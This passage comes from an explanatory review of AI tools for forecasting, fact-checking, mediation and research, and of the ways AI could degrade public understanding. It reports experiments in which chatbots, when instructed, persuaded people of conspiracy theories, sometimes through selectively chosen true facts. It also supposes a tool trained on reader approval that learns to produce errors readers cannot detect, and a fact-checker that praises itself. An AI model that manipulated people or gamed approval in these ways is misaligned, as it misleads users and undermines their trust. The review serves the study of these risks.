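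The choice of questions can also reveal answers, so removing the leaking pages would not be enough, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains. For example, a backtest run in 2026 might ask whether a minister will resign before 2030. Researchers can score that question in 2026 only if the minister has already resigned, so a forecaster that identifies the question as part of a backtest can infer the answer. Researchers can prevent this by using only questions that they could have scored whatever the answer was.

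*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces live search with a fixed archive of Reddit posts. The researchers replay questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and let the model read only posts from before a chosen cut-off. They compare each forecast with the outcome and with the market's price at the cut-off. They can move the cut-off later for newer models, whose training data would otherwise include the outcome. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is no substitute. In one study that the Metaculus review cites, models told to pretend ignorance still differed by 52% in Brier score from models that really didn't know.

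### Forecasts of events that have not happened yet

A live contest avoids all of these leaks. In Metaculus's FutureEval series, bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. That season, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, and compared the two.

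Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score for every season in which Metaculus compared it with a team of professionals. A negative score means that the professionals did better, and zero would mean a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
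| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots nearly closed a large gap in less than a year. The summer difference is far too small to show that either side was better (p = 0.935), but it does not prove an exact tie. The spring result, for example, was compatible with anything from a lead of about two points for the bots to a deficit of about five. Nine of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in spring, and four of them did so in summer.

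These scores measure accuracy, and few other results in this area are as trustworthy. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, is weaker evidence. An AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026), and AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. Luck affects who wins a contest with so many entrants, most of whom answer only some of the questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd, ahead of about 97% of the 1,130 human entrants, but it ranked in the bottom half of the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares recent Cup placings to exhibition results. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters, so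 this caution goes against the author's commercial interest.

### Have bots caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. On the second half, a system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

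The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the comparison because the superforecasters had stopped taking part two years earlier. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters to paying clients, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters in 2024 mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which are more accurate. Some bots may also have copied the market prices they were shown. One OpenAI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

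An AI system can forecast accurately by copying a good market, but this doesn't work on questions that have no market, where a new tool would be most useful. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market prices, while superforecasters beat both. FutureEval is better evidence of how well AI forecasts without copying, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts, although a bot could still look up a market on a similar question. Good Judgment also supported its argument by pointing out that Metaculus's professionals had won every season by a large margin, but that stopped being true in 2026.

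### What short-range scores show about long-range questions

Nearly all of these questions resolved within months. Good scores show that a system can find current information, estimate how often similar things have happened, and avoid overconfidence. These skills also help with twenty-year forecasts, but over twenty years the conditions that produced past frequencies can change, and these contests do not test whether a forecaster notices such changes.

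Forecasters who do well on elections and company results can share a large error about a field that is changing quickly. Alexander points out that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it did.

Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they choose a particular policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about a policy's effect. For example, cities that hire more police may have more crime because rising crime led them to hire. A system could reduce this problem by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors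 give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which are too many to ask of a person but which a machine could forecast with little computation. To test whether this works, the Institute's researchers use the strategy game *Freeciv* because, unlike with a real city, they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

The most direct test of long-range forecasting would be to take a capable model that had seen no data from the past few decades and ask it to predict what happened in them. Until someone trains such a model, AI forecasters' short-range scores are a good reason to consult them about the coming year, but only weak evidence that they can predict the coming decades.

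AI forecasts also have to improve people's beliefs. In an experiment with 991 people, those who had an AI assistant made forecasts that were 24–28% more accurate. This result is close to what the agenda's supporters want from an epistemic tool, since it measures the accuracy of the user and not only of the machine.

### Fact-checking notes and chatbot answers

Community Notes is the most widely used tool of the kind Forethought wants to extend. Since 2025, X has let user-built AI systems write notes, which must pass the same bridging-based ranking as notes by people. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 56 studies of the system. Early results suggest that notes leave readers better informed and reduce the spread of misleading posts. Speed remains a problem, because a note that appears after a post has gone viral comes too late for most readers. AI could write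 notes faster, but human ratings still take time.

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers prefer notes written by AI. A language model combined several existing notes on a post into one, and a program that simulated a varied jury picked the best version. Participants preferred this note to the best existing one about 75% of the time. The experiment measured approval, and readers are likely to approve of a clearer, more complete note, but also of a fluent one with a mistake they cannot spot.

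Meta, TikTok and YouTube have launched versions of Community Notes and say they use X's published method. Unlike X, they do not publish their code or data, so outside researchers cannot study these versions the way they have studied X's.

Many people ask a chatbot instead of reading the notes. In November 2026 NPR reported on a test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, which asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. These questions have definite answers, and a wrong answer can make someone lose their vote. In October, just before the US midterm elections, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers, but the non-profit says it got comparable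 results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers. Such questions are much easier than the political disputes that truthfulness standards would have to cover.

### Helping groups agree

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, writes statements that members of a divided group can accept. Each member first writes an opinion. One language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the group the winning draft. Members then criticise it, and the system writes revised drafts and chooses among them in the same way.

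In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on several thousand people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The mediators were ordinary participants assigned to the role, so a professional might have done better.

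The experiment measured approval and agreement, and agreement is valuable when people have to live with a joint decision. But the machine does not check facts, so if every member of a group wrongly believes that crime is rising, it may produce a well-written statement that repeats the error.

Talk to the City, an open-source program from the AI Objectives Institute, is meant for larger groups. It sorts thousands of comments into topics and links each summary to the original comments, so readers can check whether the summary is fair.

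### From small steps to a research assistant

Elicit, an AI research assistant, grew out of work on scalable oversight at Ought, a non-profit research organisation. Ought studied whether people could answer a hard question by breaking it into small steps that others could check separately. People carried out the steps in its early experiments, and language models did so in later ones. Ought argued that developers should judge AI systems by their reasoning as well as their results, because for many important questions nobody can check the final answer directly.

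Elicit, a separate company since 2023, finds papers on a question, screens them, and puts their findings in a table with the supporting passages, so a user can check one entry without rereading everything. Lau and Golder (2025) compared it with the searches behind four published evidence reviews. Elicit found about 40% of the relevant studies on average, while the original searches found about 95%, but about 42% of the papers Elicit returned were relevant, compared with less than 8% for the original searches. Elicit is therefore useful for a quick overview but risky for a medical review, where the missing studies could reverse the conclusion. The supporting passages don't solve this problem, because they only help a user check papers Elicit has found.

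### Who pays and who builds

Charitable funding has mostly supported small projects and tests. The Future of Life Foundation ran a 12-week fellowship in 2025 with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000, and in 2026 it held a competition with about $200,000 in prizes. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, paid FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting. Bot makers competed for $50,000 in the spring 2026 FutureEval season.

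Building and running a competitive forecasting bot can still take little time and money. The makers of the ten best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest had spent from less than 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work on them. Across all the makers who answered Metaculus's survey, time spent had almost no correlation with score. The 15 best prize-winning bots cost about $1.40 per question to run, and the lower half of the winners cost about 50 cents. At least in short-range forecasting, hobbyists could still compete despite the advantage that Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect wealthy organisations to gain from buying more computing power.

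## How could AI make people's beliefs worse, and can the agenda prevent it?

Epistemic security is the protection of the processes by which a society produces, shares and assesses reliable information. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) set out the idea in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute, a British centre for research on data science and AI. They held workshops on imagined crises and identified four threats. Hostile groups and people who make mistakes can disrupt public decisions more easily than before. Essential facts compete with other information for attention. Closed communities form quickly and reject information that challenges their beliefs. New technology makes it harder to tell which sources deserve trust. Because these threats interact, Seger and colleagues warned that addressing each one separately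 could do more harm than good.

In their 2026 essay for Forethought, Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt distinguish unintended harms from deliberate manipulation. Even if nobody intends harm, AI could fill hard-to-check subjects with plausible errors, make real evidence difficult to tell from fakes, and change the world faster than people can follow. Manipulators could use AI to tailor propaganda to each reader, bury an awkward fact under many readable reports, or monitor private messages and punish dissent. Some cases fall in between. For example, a company that trains its chatbot to increase profits may bias the answers without planning to deceive anyone.

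### When good advice weakens thinking

Some of the unintended harm could come from tools that work well, because people who hand their thinking over to AI may lose the ability to do it themselves. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of three main ways AI could damage a society's beliefs, along with manipulation and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas.

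In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model an economy in which people's own efforts to learn add to a stock of general knowledge that everyone shares. Accurate personal advice from AI gives people less reason to make that effort. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough in response, the shared knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice stays good. More accurate advice therefore helps people only up to a point, beyond which it leaves them worse off. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help, which favours tools for sharing and checking evidence over tools that just give an answer. These results are theoretical and depend on how much effort people would really give up.

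### Does AI persuade people more easily of the truth?

Much of the agenda depends on asymmetric persuasion, meaning that AI is better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. This is plausible, since true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. In 2024 an experiment led by Thomas Costello found that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes a later test in which believers' average confidence in a theory fell 14.6 points after a conversation with AI, from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100, compared with 1.4 points in a control group. A single message written for each person lowered it by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a conversation.

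In these tests AI argued only against the conspiracy theories, so the results could not show whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments on both sides. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot told to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

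| Chatbot | Rise when it promoted the theory | Fall when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The chatbot was not consistently better at debunking theories than at promoting them unless the researchers told it to be accurate. That simple instruction cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two thirds and barely changed the effect of debunking. In about 15% of the conversations where the chatbot was told to be accurate while promoting a theory, it did not really promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. In the rest, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving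 out their context. A truthfulness standard applied to explicit claims would have caught little of this selective presentation, because only 5.9% of the chatbot's claims were clearly false.

Another model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to mislead people even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. When they told it to promote a theory, belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build in an advantage for truth, but in this test three of the four had not done so. The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

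Training a system to persuade can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared different models, instructions, kinds of personalisation and extra training. The most persuasive combination would shift people's political views by an estimated 15.9 percentage points, against 9.4 for the average one, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and systems designed to persuade risked getting many such claims wrong. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up made more of them but was not significantly more persuasive. A company that wanted only to persuade could therefore end up spreading falsehoods that did not help it persuade.

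Some of Costello and colleagues' results are more encouraging. In their first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. When a second chatbot corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, and the researchers told participants that the first chatbot had misled them, which a real manipulator would not do.

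### Do users notice a bad adviser?

People could protect themselves by learning which AI systems to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In one experiment, the adviser was either consistently right or consistently wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident about.

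When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with a good record talked 67% of them out of their correct answer, and the one with a bad record only 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants learned which adviser to trust only when they saw the correct answers. They tended to trust the adviser at first and lose that trust only after seeing it make mistakes.

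Prior knowledge gave people some protection against misleading AI advice. Pooling four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that AI advisers were 17 percentage points more successful when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it if a participant was 90% confident at the start. The advantage was only about one point if the participant was 50% confident. It came mostly from people who were confident and correct, since they were hard to mislead. If dependence on AI leaves people with less knowledge of their own, advisers who argue for the truth may lose much of this advantage. But the questions were puzzles with little at stake, and people may check advice about their health or money more carefully.

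### From undetected errors to lasting trust

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, writing for Forethought, think powerful epistemic tools pose two main dangers. The first is epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers beliefs towards something other than the truth without its users being able to tell. Suppose a company is building a tool to clarify difficult concepts. It cannot measure clarity directly, so it trains the tool on whether readers find an explanation helpful. At first, the explanations readers like are mostly sound. With more training, the tool gets better at producing whatever readers like, including explanations with errors they cannot spot. The tool's scores keep rising, and nobody has a separate test that would reveal the problem.

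Using AI systems as judges could make this better or worse. Suppose each generation of judges passes on a fraction *r* of the previous generation's error *E* and adds a new error *e*:

*E*ₖ₊₁ = *r* × *E*ₖ + *e*

The error settles at twice *e* if *r* is 0.5, but grows by more than 20% every generation if *r* is 1.2. Nobody knows how to measure *r* for questions without checkable answers. Errors on these questions could lead governments, for example, to hand control to AI systems that have no experiences, or to mistreat ones that do.

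The second danger is trust lock-in, in which people keep trusting a tool that does not deserve it because its early adoption sustains itself. A company might release a mediocre fact-checker before a better one exists. People use it because others do, and its popularity makes it look reliable. The company then has a commercial reason to make it praise itself and disparage its rivals when users ask which fact-checker to trust. A political group could create this kind of lock-in deliberately. Jones and colleagues' results make the early stages plausible, but five short conversations cannot show that trust would last for years, and people have abandoned dominant search engines and social networks before.

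Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden compare three uses of AI to show where each danger is greatest. Forecasting is the safest, because people can check forecasts against outcomes and base their trust on the track record. It is riskier when the events are decades away, or when people trust a forecast so much that it changes what happens.

The main danger of misinformation tracking is trust lock-in, because a widely trusted judge of truth has enormous influence. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. As AI takes over this work, computing power will matter more, and irresponsible organisations can buy it just as easily.

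The risk of epistemic misalignment is greatest in conceptual research, such as work on what consciousness is, because training an AI on people's approval could easily make it persuasive instead of accurate.

### Which remedies have people tried?

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want outsiders to be able to audit how a tool works. X already allows this for Community Notes, but Meta, TikTok and YouTube do not allow it for their versions, so dishonesty in those systems would be harder to expose.

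Independent evaluation already works well for forecasting. Costello and colleagues similarly evaluated manipulation in their last experiment, and found large differences between developers that users could not have seen for themselves. Regular public tests of this kind would give developers a reason to improve.

The proposal about incentives has much less evidence behind it. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want organisations that serve the public to build the tools, because a builder makes thousands of small decisions that can favour its own interests. This is reasonable, but it rests on argument rather than a comparison of tools from different kinds of builder. They also encourage careful people to release tools early, since some tool will gain the advantage of being first anyway.

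None of these measures solves epistemic misalignment. An audit can show that a tool favours its owner, but not whether a sensible-looking way of doing philosophy leads to the truth. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden say they have no clear picture of the solution. They call for theoretical work and studies of how current tools fail.

### Questions that nobody can check

The first of three wider criticisms is that AI may be least helpful in the areas that matter most to the agenda. Developers have a clear signal to train on for code and mathematical proofs, and also for persuasion, because people react quickly. They have no such signal for philosophy or long-term strategy. AI could therefore speed up technology and manipulation while the judgement needed to handle them falls behind. In *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, a 2026 Forethought interview, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on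 cryptography and AI safety, discussed whether this lag is inevitable.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, giving about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution did not select humans for philosophical ability, yet they know things no one can verify directly, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago. AI might acquire such knowledge in a similar way, as a side effect of general intelligence.

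Bentham's Bulldog also describes two ways to train for it. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not their conclusions. This produces systems slightly better than the graders, and those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The method works only if judges at every level can recognise philosophy better than their own. In another Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

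The other method comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would see which systems did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those systems about ethics. Researchers could start testing this now by checking whether ways of reasoning that succeed in one checkable field also succeed in another. Even if they did, ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions, which success in physics would not guarantee. Agreement between the systems would also be weak evidence if they had all learned the same mistakes from the same human writing.

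For now, the criticism seems largely right. Even Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers below those of PhD students, though above those of most undergraduates. Models at that level could still be useful if they reasoned more carefully than the people who would otherwise decide.

### Does anyone know what good philosophy is?

Wei Dai's deeper concern is metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes it good. Dai argues that solving metaphilosophy seems to be the only way to be justifiably confident that AI will handle philosophical questions well. Otherwise people would be relying partly on luck. Societies that were good at technology were often good at philosophy too, but this may not hold for AI, whose abilities are more uneven than people's.

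In an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden's essay, one of the two argued that partial measures can reduce the risk even if they never produce high confidence. They added that even a full solution might not be enough, because people might not care about doing philosophy well. Dai answered that understanding can make people care, as when progress in the philosophy of mathematics and science led more people to want to do those subjects well. Dai also worried that company leaders who read about promising partial measures might conclude that they could safely press ahead.

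The two positions are compatible, since Dai asks what would justify confidence and the reply is about what would improve the odds. But Dai's point limits the reply, because without some account of good philosophy it is hard to tell whether a partial measure has improved AI reasoning or only made it more convincing. Partial measures are easiest to defend when they don't depend on such an account, as with stopping a model from flattering its users or inventing sources.

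### Would people use better tools?

The last criticism is that people may not want the truth enough to look for it. A reader raised this in a comment on Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt's essay, and suggested treating good epistemics as roughly how many people try to understand multiplied by how well they can. If a fifth of people try and half of those succeed, a tenth end up well informed. A perfect tool would raise this to a fifth, but getting everyone to try with existing tools would raise it to half.

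The two factors also affect each other. As the same reader pointed out, propagandists can succeed even if nobody believes their fakes. If there are enough fakes, people correctly conclude that the truth is hard to find, and fall back on whatever their own group believes. A tool that made checking easy could therefore restore some of people's motive to look for the truth, as well as their ability to find it.

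The persuasion experiments cannot show how many people would use such tools, because the researchers recruited people to talk to a chatbot. Those who most need correction may never choose to talk to one. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a piece of speculative fiction, describes how people might instead rely on AI systems that defend their mistaken beliefs indefinitely.

Forethought proposes reaching people through platforms and experts rather than relying on the public's curiosity. Other companies can build a tool's results into their own products, and builders can start with professionals who lose something when they are wrong. Investment firms might pay for ratings of how reliable companies' statements are, and legislative staff might check the briefings they receive. This avoids part of the motivation problem, but it gives platforms and experts more influence, which increases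 the danger of trust lock-in and political capture.

People may be motivated more by reputation than by curiosity. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of participants willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by less than nine points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The difference persisted even among people whose beliefs had not moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. That supports Forethought's idea of attaching consequences to dishonesty, at least in communities where being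 wrong is embarrassing.
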